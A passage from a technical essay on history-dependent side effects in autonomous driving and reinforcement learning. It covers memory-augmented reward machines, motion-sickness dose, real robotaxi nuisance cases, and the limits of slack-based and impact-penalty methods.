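The grid has 15 × 15 cells and two speeds, which makes 450 location-speed states. Puddles and pedestrians add none, because in a given grid the location determines whether they are present. Tracking a pattern multiplies this number by the number of values its memory can take. The table covers several patterns on a grid of this size. In each case the memory also records whether the harm has happened, which is needed to classify the finished drive.

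| Harmful pattern | What the car remembers | Values | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mud, then a clean garage | Whether it has been in mud, and whether it then entered the garage | 3 | 1,350 |
| At least three splashes in a drive | 0, 1, 2, or 3 and more | 4 | 1,800 |
| Three hard stops in a row | Length of the current run, or that the harm has happened | 4 | 1,800 |
| Three splashes within ten moves | When the recent splashes happened | 47 | 21,150 |
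| More than 25 per cent of a drive of up to 60 steps | A running score | 241 | 108,450 |

The rule about ten moves needs more memory than the rule about the whole drive because the car has to track when each recent splash will stop counting. The last nine moves may contain no splashes (one case), one splash (nine cases) or two (36 cases). One more value records that the harm has already happened.

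The running score for the 25 per cent rule equals 4 × (fast puddle steps) − (steps so far) and must not be above zero at the end of the drive. In up to 60 steps, it ranges from −60, if none are fast puddle steps, to 180, if all are. That range contains 241 whole numbers, which gives up to 108,450 states.

The car doesn't need all of these values. A score of 46 or more requires at least 16 fast puddle steps, which is more than a quarter of any drive of up to 60 steps, so all such scores can share one value. A score of −45 or less requires at least 45 other steps, after which the car can no longer go over the limit, so these scores can share another. The 90 scores in between keep their own values, which makes 92 values and 41,400 states.

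The box-pushing rule may need more memory, even though it also uses percentages. If the robot pushes the box over the same part of the rug twice, the dirty area doesn't grow, so a count of dirty steps would overstate the area. An exact memory has to record which cells are already dirty, and a rug of 20 cells could have up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the robot never crosses the same cell twice, a count is enough.

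### Why no finite memory decides the 25 per cent rule for every drive

The score needed a limit of 60 steps. If a drive can be any length, no deterministic machine with a finite number of nodes can apply the rule correctly.

To prove this, suppose that such a machine exists and has M nodes. Consider M + 1 drives that begin with 1, 2, 3, …, M + 1 fast puddle steps. There are more drives than nodes, so at least two drives put the machine in the same node after these steps. Let these two have i and j fast puddle steps, with i smaller than j.

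Now add 3i ordinary steps to both drives. The machine starts from the same node and receives the same facts, so it ends in the same node and gives both drives the same verdict. But the two drives belong in different categories:

i / (i + 3i) = 25 per cent, which is acceptable

j / (j + 3i) > 25 per cent, which is a mild side effect

The machine therefore gets one of them wrong. The proof requires a road on which the car can take any number of steps of each kind, for example by driving in circles.

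The same argument gives a minimum number of nodes for shorter drives. If drives have at most 60 steps, the beginnings with 1 to 15 fast puddle steps must all lead to different nodes, so the machine needs at least 15 nodes. This minimum grows in proportion to the maximum drive length, so no encoding can keep the memory small on long routes.

Srivastava and colleagues use controllers that move between nodes at random. The proof above does not cover these, but a related argument does. After k fast puddle steps, a random machine with M nodes has some probability of being in each node, which gives a list of M numbers between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many values of k, so two of these lists must be almost identical, say those for i and j fast puddle steps, with i smaller than j. Adding the same 3i ordinary steps to both cannot increase the difference between the lists, so the machine gives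 almost the same probability of "mild" in both cases. It therefore cannot be right with a probability of at least 60 per cent on every drive. The argument does not rule out a random machine that favours the right answer by a margin that shrinks as drives get longer.

### Machines with counters and stacks

One way around the limit is to add counters to the machine's fixed set of nodes, as *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) does. A counter can grow indefinitely but cannot go below zero, so for the 25 per cent rule, one counter can hold the size of the running score while the node records its sign. The rule then has a short and exact description for drives of any length.

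Some later versions are more restrictive. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) requires every counter to have a finite range and only decrease. This suits an allowance of splashes that counts down from three to zero, but not a score that can rise and fall. The method also converts the counters back into ordinary nodes before learning. Donnelly and colleagues allow the machine to store variables, including counters, so it may have infinitely many nodes.

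Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack to the reward machine. A stack is a list in which the machine can read and change only the top entry. In one of their tests, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by the same route. The machine puts each outward move on the stack, then removes the moves one by one as the agent returns.

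Planning can still be hard when the description is short, because the planner may need a different action for each counter value or each possible set of stack contents. In the maze, the number of possible stack contents grows exponentially with the length of the route. Varricchione and colleagues therefore trained some agents whose actions depended only on the top entry of the stack. These agents learned the task in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells, while agents with access to the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. One type of agent that used counters instead of a stack solved the smallest maze, and another solved none.

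The top entry is enough in the maze because it gives the next move to reverse, but it would not be enough for the 25 per cent rule. If the stack stored the running score as a pile of identical tokens, the top token would show only whether the score was positive or negative. A car with a score of −40 can take 13 more fast puddle steps in a row and stay within the limit, while a car with a score of −1 cannot take one unless more ordinary steps follow. The planner must therefore track the score itself, so its problem still grows with the length of the drive, but only linearly, which is far better than in the maze.

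A neural network with general-purpose memory can instead learn what to remember, but Varricchione and colleagues found that this worked less well than a stack machine. Their agents had to touch moving balls in an order that depended on earlier contacts. On the larger of two maps, only the agent with the stack machine learned the task.

### The case against a larger state

Srivastava and colleagues object that adding history to the state may make planning for the main task intractable. This objection seems weak for a single count on the driving grid, because a planner can easily handle 1,800 states. It is stronger when there are several patterns, because the numbers of memory values multiply. Tracking the mud, the three splashes and the three hard stops together takes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 values and 21,600 states. Adding the 25 per cent rule, even in its reduced form with 92 values, gives almost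 two million states. Bacchus and colleagues concede that their method works poorly if the relevant history is long, though they regard this as inherent in treating such a problem as an MDP.

Another objection is that changing a deployed system's reward function requires extensive evaluation to make sure the change introduces no new risks, as Saisubramanian and colleagues note. Srivastava and colleagues respond by keeping the memory in a small controller outside the task model, so engineers don't have to edit the part that predicts where the car will go and how long the trip will take. They can test the controller separately on recorded drives and replace it if the next passenger has a different limit.

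This answers only part of the objection. The planner still has to consider pairs of states and nodes, so a splash counter with four values leads to 1,800 states whether it is inside or outside the task model. The car will also drive differently once the planner uses the controller, and somebody has to test the new behaviour in either case.

The most serious difficulty is that a designer can add a counter only for a known pattern. Formulas, shields and handwritten reward machines have the same limitation, and many side effects are discovered only after deployment. Remembering everything as a precaution is impractical, because just ten variables of the form "this has happened at least once" could multiply the number of states by 1,024. An algorithm can instead learn the memory from data. Toro Icarte and colleagues infer reward machines from recorded runs, and Srivastava and colleagues learn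 their controller from drives that people have labelled. Both methods still assume that somebody supplies the labelling function, and the learned machine cannot count puddles if that function has no label for them.

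## Which side effects of real driving depend on history?

The 25 per cent puddle rule and the rules for the dirty rug and the server room are invented. Some documented driving cases also involve harm that builds up, but the evidence that history matters is stronger for some cases than for others. A complaint about repetition does not prove that a side effect is non-Markovian, because fifty small nuisances may simply add up to a large one.

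### Motion sickness

One bend seldom makes a passenger sick, but an hour of bends can. ISO 2631-1, an international standard on how vibration affects the human body, treats the build-up as a dose. Souman, Bos and Bloothoofd (2025), in *Motion sickness predictions for floating wind turbine motion data*, give the formula for this motion sickness dose value (MSDV):

MSDV = ( ∫₀ᵀ a_w(t)² dt )^½

Here T is the length of the exposure in seconds, and a_w(t) is the vertical acceleration at time t, weighted by frequency. Motion that repeats about once every six seconds (0.16 Hz) gets the most weight, and motion outside 0.1 to 0.5 Hz gets little. The percentage of people who will vomit is roughly a third of the dose.

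If the weighted acceleration has a steady strength a, the dose is a√T, so four times the exposure doubles the dose. Repeating an uneven drive four times also doubles the dose, because the integral becomes four times as large. The table uses an invented strength of 0.5 m/s².

| Exposure | Dose (m/s^1.5) | Predicted share who vomit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 15 | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 21 | 7% |
| 1 hour | 30 | 10% |
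| 4 hours | 60 | 20% |

The single act here is taking a bend or braking, and the history is all the weighted motion since the trip began. Two identical half-hours give √2 times the dose of one, so the dose is not an additive penalty, but its square is additive. A car that has to keep the dose below 30 can therefore store one running total, add a_w² times the step length at every step, and keep the total below 900. If the designer rounds this total to 100 levels, the 450 location-speed states of the driving grid become 45,000.

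Besides the running total, the car has to store some information about the last several seconds of motion, because the weighting depends on frequency and an acceleration at a single instant has no frequency. A filter keeps this information in a few numbers, so the complete record is still small.

According to this formula, the same stretch of road adds less harm late in a trip than early on. In the table's example, the first 15 minutes add 5 percentage points to the share of people who vomit, while the fourth 15 minutes add only 1.3. The passenger in the puddle story, by contrast, minds the tenth splash more than the first.

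Some measures of passenger comfort do not accumulate like this. Asua, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort in Car Passengers*, recorded accelerations while three drivers each drove two cars along a 26 km route near Bilbao. They calculated the motion sickness dose and a comfort index from the same standard. The index combines root-mean-square accelerations, so its formula divides the integral by the duration T before taking the square root.

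Suppose ten minutes on a winding road give an index of 0.6 m/s², and ten perfectly smooth minutes on a motorway follow. The index for the whole trip falls to 0.42, which moves the rating from the border between "a little" and "fairly" uncomfortable to clearly "a little", but the dose does not change. The comfort index therefore has the same loophole as the 25 per cent puddle rule.

Researchers disagree about how well the dose formula fits cars. It comes from work on seasickness and covers only vertical motion. *Beyond Seasickness* (Bos, Diels and Souman, 2022) points out that vertical motion in cars is mostly too fast to make people sick, while braking and cornering produce more motion in the range that does. Asua and colleagues found that forward and sideways accelerations contributed much more to discomfort than vertical ones. *Multi-Criteria Evaluation for Sorting Motion Planner Alternatives*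 cites later work by Turner and others as validating the dose for road vehicles and horizontal motion, but Souman and colleagues regard the standard's formula as unvalidated for horizontal motion.

The disagreement is about how to weight the motion. Souman and colleagues describe a revised model, based on laboratory studies with 107 participants, in which the most sickening frequency is 0.23 Hz and sideways motion counts for less, but the input is still an accumulated dose. *Quantifying the Relative Contributions of Exposure Time, ECG, GSR, and Vibration-Derived Features* provides separate evidence of accumulation from an experiment with ten successive vibration trials. Trial number predicted sickness better than any physiological or vibration measurement did, and symptoms grew from one trial to the next. The vibration profiles were fixed, so the experiment does not show that exposure time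 could replace the dose on a real road.

Motion sickness is the best-supported case of a history-dependent side effect in driving, and automation makes it more common. Bos and colleagues estimate that 60 to 70 per cent of passengers get carsick at some point. Only about 30 per cent of the people in cars today are passengers, so it affects roughly a fifth of all occupants. In a fully automated car, everybody is a passenger. A human driver can also drive more gently or stop when somebody complains, and so takes account of history that the car's model leaves out.

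### Swerving and needless braking

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2018) tested five cars with systems that steer to keep the car in its lane but leave the human driver responsible. A 2016 Tesla Model S stayed in its lane in only 5 of 18 runs, six on each of three hills. The crest of a hill hides the lane markings beyond it, and the car swerved left and right until it found its place in the lane again. This jolted the test drivers, and the car rarely warned them to take over.

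The 2021 survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues lists this swerving as a documented negative side effect that can startle drivers, especially on curvy and hilly roads. The IIHS results support only the part about hills. On curves, the same car stayed in its lane in 17 of 18 runs and overcorrected once.

Drivers make steering corrections all the time, but the corrections become alarming when they alternate right, left, right. To recognise this pattern, the car would have to store the direction of its last correction and how many times the corrections have changed direction since the crest. If it counts these reversals as 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more, it needs only nine values, including one for "no correction yet".

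Much of the harm in this case can be identified with even less memory. In 12 of the 18 runs the car crossed the lane line, which its position at that moment is enough to show. Crossing the line is arguably not a side effect, because the system's task was to stay in the lane. Only the jolting and the loss of confidence fall outside that task, and IIHS did not measure either one separately.

Unexpected slowing in the same tests is less dramatic but fits the definition better. A 2018 Tesla Model 3 slowed down unexpectedly 12 times in 180 miles, and seven of these events coincided with tree shadows on the road. IIHS judged that none created unsafe conditions, because the braking was mild and short. But it warned that drivers who feel their car brakes erratically may stop using adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set speed and distance) and lose its safety benefits.

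Hardly anyone would switch the system off after one brief slowdown, so the history that matters is the number of unexplained slowdowns. The car could count them if it can detect afterwards that nothing was in the way. The count would have to carry over from one trip to the next, since a driver who loses patience on Thursday may be reacting to Monday's drive. Both formal definitions of side effects cover only what happens before a task ends, so they would miss an effect that builds up over several trips. IIHS raised the loss of trust only as a possibility and did not follow drivers to see whether it happened.

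### Many cars in one dead-end street

In 2021, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, kept driving to the closed end of 15th Avenue in San Francisco, making a multi-point turn and leaving. They had human drivers aboard for emergencies, according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street*. One resident said that up to 50 came each day, "literally every five minutes". Another said that it had gone on for six or eight weeks, the technology site Silicon UK reported.

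These numbers are consistent only if the cars came in bunches. At one car every five minutes, 50 visits would take about four hours, and a full day would bring 288.

Each turn was ordinary. Waymo, quoted in Government Technology, said that cars heading north on that block had to turn round because of "Slow Streets" signs on Lake Street, part of a city programme to reduce traffic there.

The history here is spread across a fleet, so no single car's trajectory contains it. If 50 different cars each visit the street once in a day, each car's record contains one visit, just as it would if the other 49 had stayed away. Even a complete record of one car's actions is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases.

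The 2023 definition by Srivastava and colleagues covers only one system's trajectory, so it excludes this case. The 2022 definition can include it if a designer treats other cars' visits as part of the environment. The side effect becomes Markovian if the company keeps a count of the day's visits and shares it with every car.

A shared count also changes the planning problem. With a limit of ten visits a day, the count takes 11 values, and one car on the driving grid has 450 × 11 = 4,950 states. But other cars change the count while this one is driving, so the planner has to predict their visits or plan for all the cars jointly. Planning jointly for two cars requires 450 × 450 × 11 states, or about 2.2 million. It would be simpler for the company's dispatch system to remove the street from every car's map after the tenth visit.

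The cars on 15th Avenue could be hours apart, whereas the agents in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* cause harm by acting at the same time.

Whether the company needs a shared count depends on how the nuisance grows with the number of visits. If each visit disturbs the residents by the same small amount, the company can give each car a small penalty for entering the street, and no car needs to know about the others. If residents don't mind a few visits but find dozens intolerable, the cars need the count. We can't tell from the reports which is true, because the residents complained about the rate and nobody asked them how they would have felt about five cars a day.

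### Honking at night

Another San Francisco case gives better evidence that people's reactions change. On 28 July 2024, Waymo cars began honking at one another in a parking lot at 2nd and Harrison streets, where they wait and recharge between rides. *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (Kothari, 2024) explains that the cars honked when they sensed an object or another car getting too close. The Star's *Endless honking of Waymo’s driverless taxis wakes a neighbourhood* (2024) describes them filling the lot before dawn and honking as they moved in and out of one another's paths.

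The Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quotes a neighbour, Randol White, who at first found the honking "really funny". By the time of the article, it had gone on for two weeks and often woke him at night. If the same honk amuses someone on the first day and annoys him after a fortnight, no fixed penalty per honk can describe his reaction, because the penalty would have to change sign.

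This is one man's account, and the time of day could be a competing explanation. A honk that wakes somebody at four in the morning is harmful even if it is the first, and the time of day is a fact about the present. White may have been awake when he heard the honks he found funny. The case probably combines a Markovian harm, being woken, with a history-dependent one, being woken repeatedly. Tracking the second would require a record of the number of honks at that address on recent nights. Like the record of visits to 15th Avenue, it has to cover all the cars, because it takes at least two of them to produce a honk.

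Preventing the honking may not require a record of earlier honks. A horn is meant to warn a person, but in the lot one empty car was honking at another. If the car's state shows that it is in its own company's lot and that the vehicle in front is driverless, a rule against honking there removes the nuisance from the first night. Finding a reliable rule still took at least two software updates, and NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reported that the problem continued.

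### Statistical tests of driving data

Statistical tests can show whether recorded driving has the Markov property. *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) applies such a test to cars following other cars. The state consists of the speed of the car in front, the speed of the car behind and the gap between them. The test checks whether these three values predict the next three as well as the whole history does.

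Li and colleagues used two public datasets. The first, from the self-driving fleet of the ride-hailing company Lyft, provided 21 recordings of an automated car following another vehicle and 134 of a human driver doing so, averaging about a minute and a half each. The second, from a university laboratory, provided 54 automated and 61 human two-minute segments from public roads in Tampa, Florida. The automated cars in Tampa were two Lincoln saloons using adaptive cruise control.

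The test checks whether the prediction errors of two neural networks are correlated. One network predicts a later state from the state just before it, and the other predicts an earlier state from the state just after it. If the process is Markovian, the errors are uncorrelated, because the states in between contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. A correlation means that some of that information is missing from those states.

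When the test rejected the Markov property, Li and colleagues tried longer memories. The Markov order is the length of the shortest memory that the test did not reject. An order of one second means the present state is enough. The table gives their results for a strict and a looser standard of evidence against the Markov property (significance levels of 0.01 and 0.05).

| Data | Driver | Markovian at 0.01 | Markovian at 0.05 | Mean order at 0.01 | Mean order at 0.05 |
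|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Automated | 81% | 71% | 1.48 s | 1.81 s |
| Lyft | Human | 67% | 60% | 1.49 s | 2.11 s |
| Tampa | Automated | 54% | 33% | 1.74 s | 2.63 s |
| Tampa | Human | 31% | 25% | 3.18 s | 4.13 s |

Automated cars passed the test more often in both collections, but the mean order differed significantly only in the Tampa data. The Lyft comparison is also uncertain, because each of its 21 automated recordings changes the pass rate by almost five percentage points. Passing is only weak evidence that driving doesn't depend on the past, since a test on a short recording can easily miss a real dependence.

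Li and colleagues attribute the longer orders of human drivers to their use of past information. Information missing from the three variables could produce the same result. Human drivers can also see brake lights and the traffic two cars ahead, which the variables don't include. If a driver slows down because of a queue further on, the recorded history may help predict the slowdown even though the driver is reacting only to what is visible now.

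These tests concern how cars move, not the harm they cause. A recording can pass the test perfectly while a passenger gets sicker, because speed and distance can predict the next speed without predicting nausea. A few seconds of memory are also enough to predict movement in most of the recordings, whereas the motion sickness dose covers the whole trip and the neighbours in San Francisco were reacting to weeks of traffic or noise.

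### Harm that one act settles

The documented side effects that depend on history are mostly nausea, irritation and lost sleep. A collision, the most serious harm on the road, can be identified from the current state alone. When IIHS drove its test cars at 31 mph towards a stationary target with only automatic emergency braking switched on, the two Teslas hit it. Each car's position and speed at that moment are enough to establish the harm, regardless of how many targets it had avoided before.

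The same goes for a near miss on a public road. A Mercedes E-Class travelling at about 55 mph briefly detected a pickup truck stopped at a traffic light, then lost track of it and maintained its speed until the IIHS engineer braked. A penalty on the collision itself does not depend on history, so it is Markovian, even though a car has to plan several seconds ahead to avoid the crash. An ordinary planner works backwards from the penalty to find when to brake.

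A single act can also settle some questions of comfort. Asua and colleagues cite two limits from earlier studies for the acceleration that passengers find acceptable, 1.47 and 2 m/s². In one IIHS test, a Volvo S90 braked at 1.1 g, or about 10.8 m/s², just over a second before it would have hit the target. That deceleration is more than five times the higher limit, however smooth the rest of the drive was. Even the stops that IIHS called relatively gradual, at 0.2 to 0.3 g, were at or above the higher limit, so whether a stop counts as uncomfortable depends heavily on the limit chosen.

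Other side effects occur because the car's model lacks a fact, even if they seem to depend on how long the car has waited. In Boston, automated cars stopped for seagulls standing in the road because the cars were instructed not to hit obstacles and their model did not include the fact that a gull moves away when a car edges forward. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, developers solved the problem by adding that fact, and the cars did not have to track how long or how often a gull had held them up.

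## Why do methods built for single actions fail on histories?

If a single action is enough to cause a harm, a planner can avoid the harm by penalizing that action. The lexicographic Markov decision process (LMDP) method works this way. "Lexicographic" means that it ranks its objectives, with the task first, so the planner considers side effects only when it chooses among plans that are good enough for the task.

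Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein outlined the method in a short 2020 abstract, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, and developed it in a full paper the same year and in their 2022 paper. The method fails on histories because it needs a penalty for every state-action pair. It also often can't use the slack the user has granted, a weakness unrelated to history.

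### The task first, then the side effects

The method leaves the car's navigation model unchanged and adds a second reward function, R_N, which gives the side-effect penalty for each action in each state. Saisubramanian and colleagues chose not to combine the two functions into a weighted sum, partly because that would require converting between different units, such as minutes of travel and the cost of cleaning a rug. The weights are also hard to tune, and a weighted sum may not guarantee how well the system does its task. Keeping the functions separate also prevents mistakes in the new penalties from corrupting the part of the model that gets the car to its destination.

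The planner makes two passes. In the first it ignores side effects and computes Q(s, a), the expected discounted reward if the car takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for the task. The *shortfall* of an action is the difference between the best Q in that state and the action's own Q. The planner keeps an action only if

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ≤ η, where η = (1 − γ)ζ

Here ζ is the slack and γ is the discount factor. In the second pass, the planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected side-effect penalty, using only the remaining actions.

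The factor (1 − γ) keeps a policy's total loss within the user's limit, the slack ζ. The total loss is the expected discounted sum of the shortfalls of the policy's actions. If no action loses more than η = (1 − γ)ζ, the total is at most η(1 + γ + γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ) = ζ, however bad the learned penalties are.

### Finding the least slack

Users may not know how much slack a harmless trip would take, so Saisubramanian and colleagues provide an algorithm that calculates it:

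1. Solve the original model for the task alone and note the best value from the start state.
2. Disable every action that has any chance of causing a side effect.
3. Solve the model again. If the task is now impossible, the answer is infinity, and the user has to choose a slack.
4. Otherwise, the slack is the difference between the two values.

On the toy road, the algorithm returns 0.98, the extra cost of slowing down for the puddle.

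The algorithm aims to eliminate side effects completely, regardless of how much extra slack the last improvement requires. In an example from the 2022 paper, a slack of a quarter of the task's value leaves an expected penalty of 3, and a slack of half the value removes it. Many users would choose the smaller slack. In the paper's test problems, the calculated slack was lower, typically within 15 per cent of the cost of the task.

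### Learning the penalty from feedback

The car starts with no data on splashes, so it has to collect examples. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, then generalizes from these examples to situations the car has no feedback on. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback on the 15 by 15 driving grid and in a box-pushing task. They used five driving grids with different starts, goals, puddles and pedestrians, and set penalties of 5 for mild splashes and 10 for severe ones. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

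The table gives their findings for side effects that the system could avoid.

| Feedback | How the system gets its examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | It picks state-action pairs at random, and a person gives the exact penalty | A significant reduction in harm with 500 queries |
| Strict approval | It picks pairs at random, and a person rejects every harmful action | A significant reduction with 500 queries |
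| Lenient approval | The same, but the person rejects only severe harm | Weaker, because mild harm goes unreported |
| Corrections | A person watches a trip, stops the system before a harmful action and names a better one | Needed few examples |
| Demonstrations | A person performs the task, and the system compares each action with its own plan | Unreliable even with many examples, but better than no feedback |
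| Exploration | The system tries random actions in a simulator and receives the penalties | Worked after a reasonable number of episodes |

Random queries cover this grid easily. The learner's three features (speed, puddle and pedestrian) make only eight combinations, so 500 random examples can include each one many times. But few people could give an exact penalty for a splash in a randomly chosen cell. Approving or rejecting an action is easier, but the car then assigns the maximum penalty of 10 to every rejected action, including the mild ones.

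Corrections and demonstrations produce false labels. If the person corrects a fast move ahead to a slow move ahead, the car labels the other seven actions in that cell as harmful, although three of them are slow moves that splash nobody. With demonstrations, the car labels its own move as harmful wherever the person did something different, even if the person only preferred another street. The car also learns nothing about streets that the person didn't use.

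When harm was unavoidable, most kinds of human feedback worked about as well as before. The test used only the box-pushing robot, because a car can always avoid harm by slowing down. Strict approval did worse, since a robot that gives every harm the same penalty can't choose the milder one. Demonstrations did better than before and matched the other methods.

Exploration mostly produced examples close to the car's usual route. These examples were enough, because those are the states that matter for the task. It made little difference whether the car chose a random action 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time.

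Later work lets the system choose what to ask. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, group similar states and direct more questions to the groups where the robot's predictions have been wrong. The robot also chooses the format of each question, based on how much it has learned from that format, how much effort the format requires and how likely the person is to answer. In four simulated tasks, a robot using this method caused about as much harm as one using the best alternative, or less.

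The order of the formats also mattered. Demonstrations followed by corrections worked better with a small budget when a robot pushed a box, but corrections had to come first when a robot had to pass fragile vases. Avoiding harm raised the average cost in a navigation task from 36.1 to 49.2. Anand and Saisubramanian simulated the human answers in three tasks and used recorded demonstrations and gaze data in the fourth, a video game. They assumed that feedback is immediate and accurate, so it isn't known how well the method works when a passenger complains twenty moves late. Each answer also concerns only one action in one state.

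### What a threshold does to each step

A passenger might accept two splashes but object to the third. No sum of penalties for single moves can express this limit, so the method doesn't cover it, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. The problem affects every step of the method.

This passenger can't answer a random query about whether a fast crossing is acceptable without knowing how many came before it. With corrections, the passenger watches the whole drive and can intervene at the third splash, but the car then has three examples with identical features, two with a penalty of 0 and one with a penalty of 10. A model that minimises squared error predicts 3.3 for each, so the first splash is rated as bad as the third, and the planner slows down at every puddle if its slack allows.

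The slack calculation also goes wrong. Under the 25 per cent puddle rule, a drive of 28 moves with eight fast crossings and nobody near is harmful. Slowing down at one puddle would make it acceptable, so the necessary slack is 1, ignoring the discount. But the algorithm must classify each crossing as harmful or harmless on its own. It returns 0 if it classifies them as harmless, because it disables none, and 8 if it classifies them as harmful, because it disables all eight (assuming no detour needs less slack).

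In the last step, the planner chooses one action for each state, regardless of how many people the car has already splashed. Adding a splash counter to the state would fix all of these steps, but it would not fix how the method divides its slack.

### A slack that the planner cannot spend

Srivastava and colleagues demonstrate this second failure with an example on a row of four cells. A robot has to push a box to a goal, and a rug is on the way. Pushing the bare box over the rug dirties it, which is an ordinary Markovian side effect. The robot can prevent this by wrapping the box in a protective sheet, at a cost of 5. The slack is also 5, so the user has agreed to accept the full extra cost of wrapping.

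Even with a perfect model of the harm, the LMDP method produces a policy that dirties the rug. With a discount factor of 0.99, the allowance in each state is η = 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. Wrapping the box has a shortfall of almost 5, about a hundred times the allowance, so the first pass removes that action. Srivastava and colleagues' planner applies the slack only to the total, and its policy wraps the box.

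The allowance is so small because the formula assumes a loss at every step of an endless task. Real tasks end, so the share reserved for later steps goes unused. With γ = 0.99, a car that used its full allowance at every move would use only about a quarter of the slack in a drive of 28 moves, and about 5 per cent in a task of five moves.

When a single action causes a shortfall, the rule requires a slack of at least that shortfall divided by (1 − γ). The table applies this to the test problems from 2022 and 2023.

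| Action | Shortfall | Discount factor | Smallest slack that permits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow move through a puddle, 2022 grid | 1 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Slow move through a puddle, 2023 grid | 1 | 0.99 | 100 |
| Wrapping the box | almost 5 | 0.99 | almost 500 |

A fast drive of 28 successful moves has a discounted cost of 15.2 with the first discount factor and 24.5 with the second. To let the car slow down once, the user would therefore have to grant a slack greater than the cost of the whole trip. The same conflict appears on the toy road, where the algorithm returns a slack of 0.98 and the planner turns it into an allowance of 0.0098 per state. The slow move has a shortfall of 1, so it remains forbidden.

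This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 driving tests, in which the LMDP method reduced splashing with a slack far below 20. The car may have steered around puddles on routes of equal length, which uses no slack, or the planner may have applied the slack less strictly than the formula requires. If the first explanation is right, the tests provide little evidence about streets where the car must slow down.

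Anand and Saisubramanian instead use a weighted sum of task reward and side-effect penalty, with both weights set to 1 in their tests. With equal weights, wrapping the box for 5 is worthwhile whenever it prevents a penalty of more than 5. The sum has no per-state limit, but it also doesn't limit the total loss, and limiting that loss was the reason for putting the task first.

### Penalties for changing the world

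All these methods need somebody to report the harm. Another family of methods tries to manage without such reports by discouraging large changes of any kind. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) gives their general form:

R(sₜ) = R_task(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ)

Here bₜ is a *baseline state*, d measures how much the current state differs from it, and λ weights that difference. The baseline can be the state at the start of the task, but then the penalty also covers changes the system didn't cause, such as rain filling a puddle. An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing.

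Researchers have proposed several ways to measure the difference:

- *Relative reachability* penalises the system for making states harder to reach than they are from the baseline. After a robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.
- *Attainable utility* uses a set of additional goals and penalises changes in how well the system could pursue them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains the idea behind it, which is that an action with large effects on many such goals probably affects what people really want as well.
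- *Future-task* methods reward the system for remaining able to do other jobs later. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, generate this reward automatically, so the designer doesn't have to list what the system should leave alone.

These penalties work for broken vases but not for splashes. In the driving grid, a fast move and a slow move through a puddle lead to the same cell. The resulting states don't record the splash and differ only in speed, which the car can change at its next move. Either way, the car can still reach the same cells, pursue the same goals and do the same future jobs. The penalty is therefore practically the same whether or not the car soaks somebody, and it is the same for the tenth splash as for the first.

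These methods fail partly because the state records too little. If it included wet pedestrians or past splashes, the penalty would account for them. Saisubramanian and colleagues make a related point in their survey, that such methods depend heavily on how faithfully the state represents the world. However, a richer state still doesn't settle which changes are bad.

Suppose the state includes a splash counter that never goes down and has the values 0, 1, 2, and 3 or more. The first splash makes a quarter of all states unreachable, namely those with a count of 0. The second and third splashes each make another quarter unreachable. Relative reachability therefore penalizes the first three splashes equally, although the passenger objects only to the third, and it doesn't penalize any splash from the fourth on.

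A counter of *slow* puddle crossings would have the same effect, and the car would be penalized for driving considerately. The designer has to record splashes but not slow crossings, which requires already knowing that splashes are the problem. With that knowledge, penalizing the third splash directly is simpler and more accurate.

Another objection is that a penalty may protect only the system's own ability to complete tasks. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues argue that the system's effects on others also need explicit consideration. This helps with splashes, because a soaked pedestrian may have to go home and change before work, while the car loses no abilities. If the state records who is wet, a penalty on the pedestrians' lost opportunities counts each new victim equally. This matches the harm to pedestrians but does not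 capture the passenger's limited patience.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested a penalty of this family in 2022, with an inaction baseline. The original version didn't fit their setting, so they used a model of the harm, which the system had learned through random queries, to calculate the difference from the baseline. The penalty performed poorly however many queries the system made. With a perfect model of the harm it performed much better, and sometimes close to the best possible result, which suggests that knowing what counts as harm mattered more than having a formula for change.

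Two proposals from 2026 improve other parts of the approach. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on attainable utility but adjusts the weight λ during operation, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. It also accepts any scoring function in place of the original measure. Such a function could take the drive's full history as input and count splashes, but someone would have to supply it.

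*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares each action with a reference action, which the designer can specify or take from an existing policy. At each step it subtracts a multiple of the harm rate from the outcome, then adds up the discounted results. One of its examples is surgery for early-stage patients, which may cause complications that a less invasive treatment would avoid. Because the method penalizes harm separately at each step, it also can't represent a threshold on the number of harmful steps unless the state already includes that count.

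### Harm that several agents cause together

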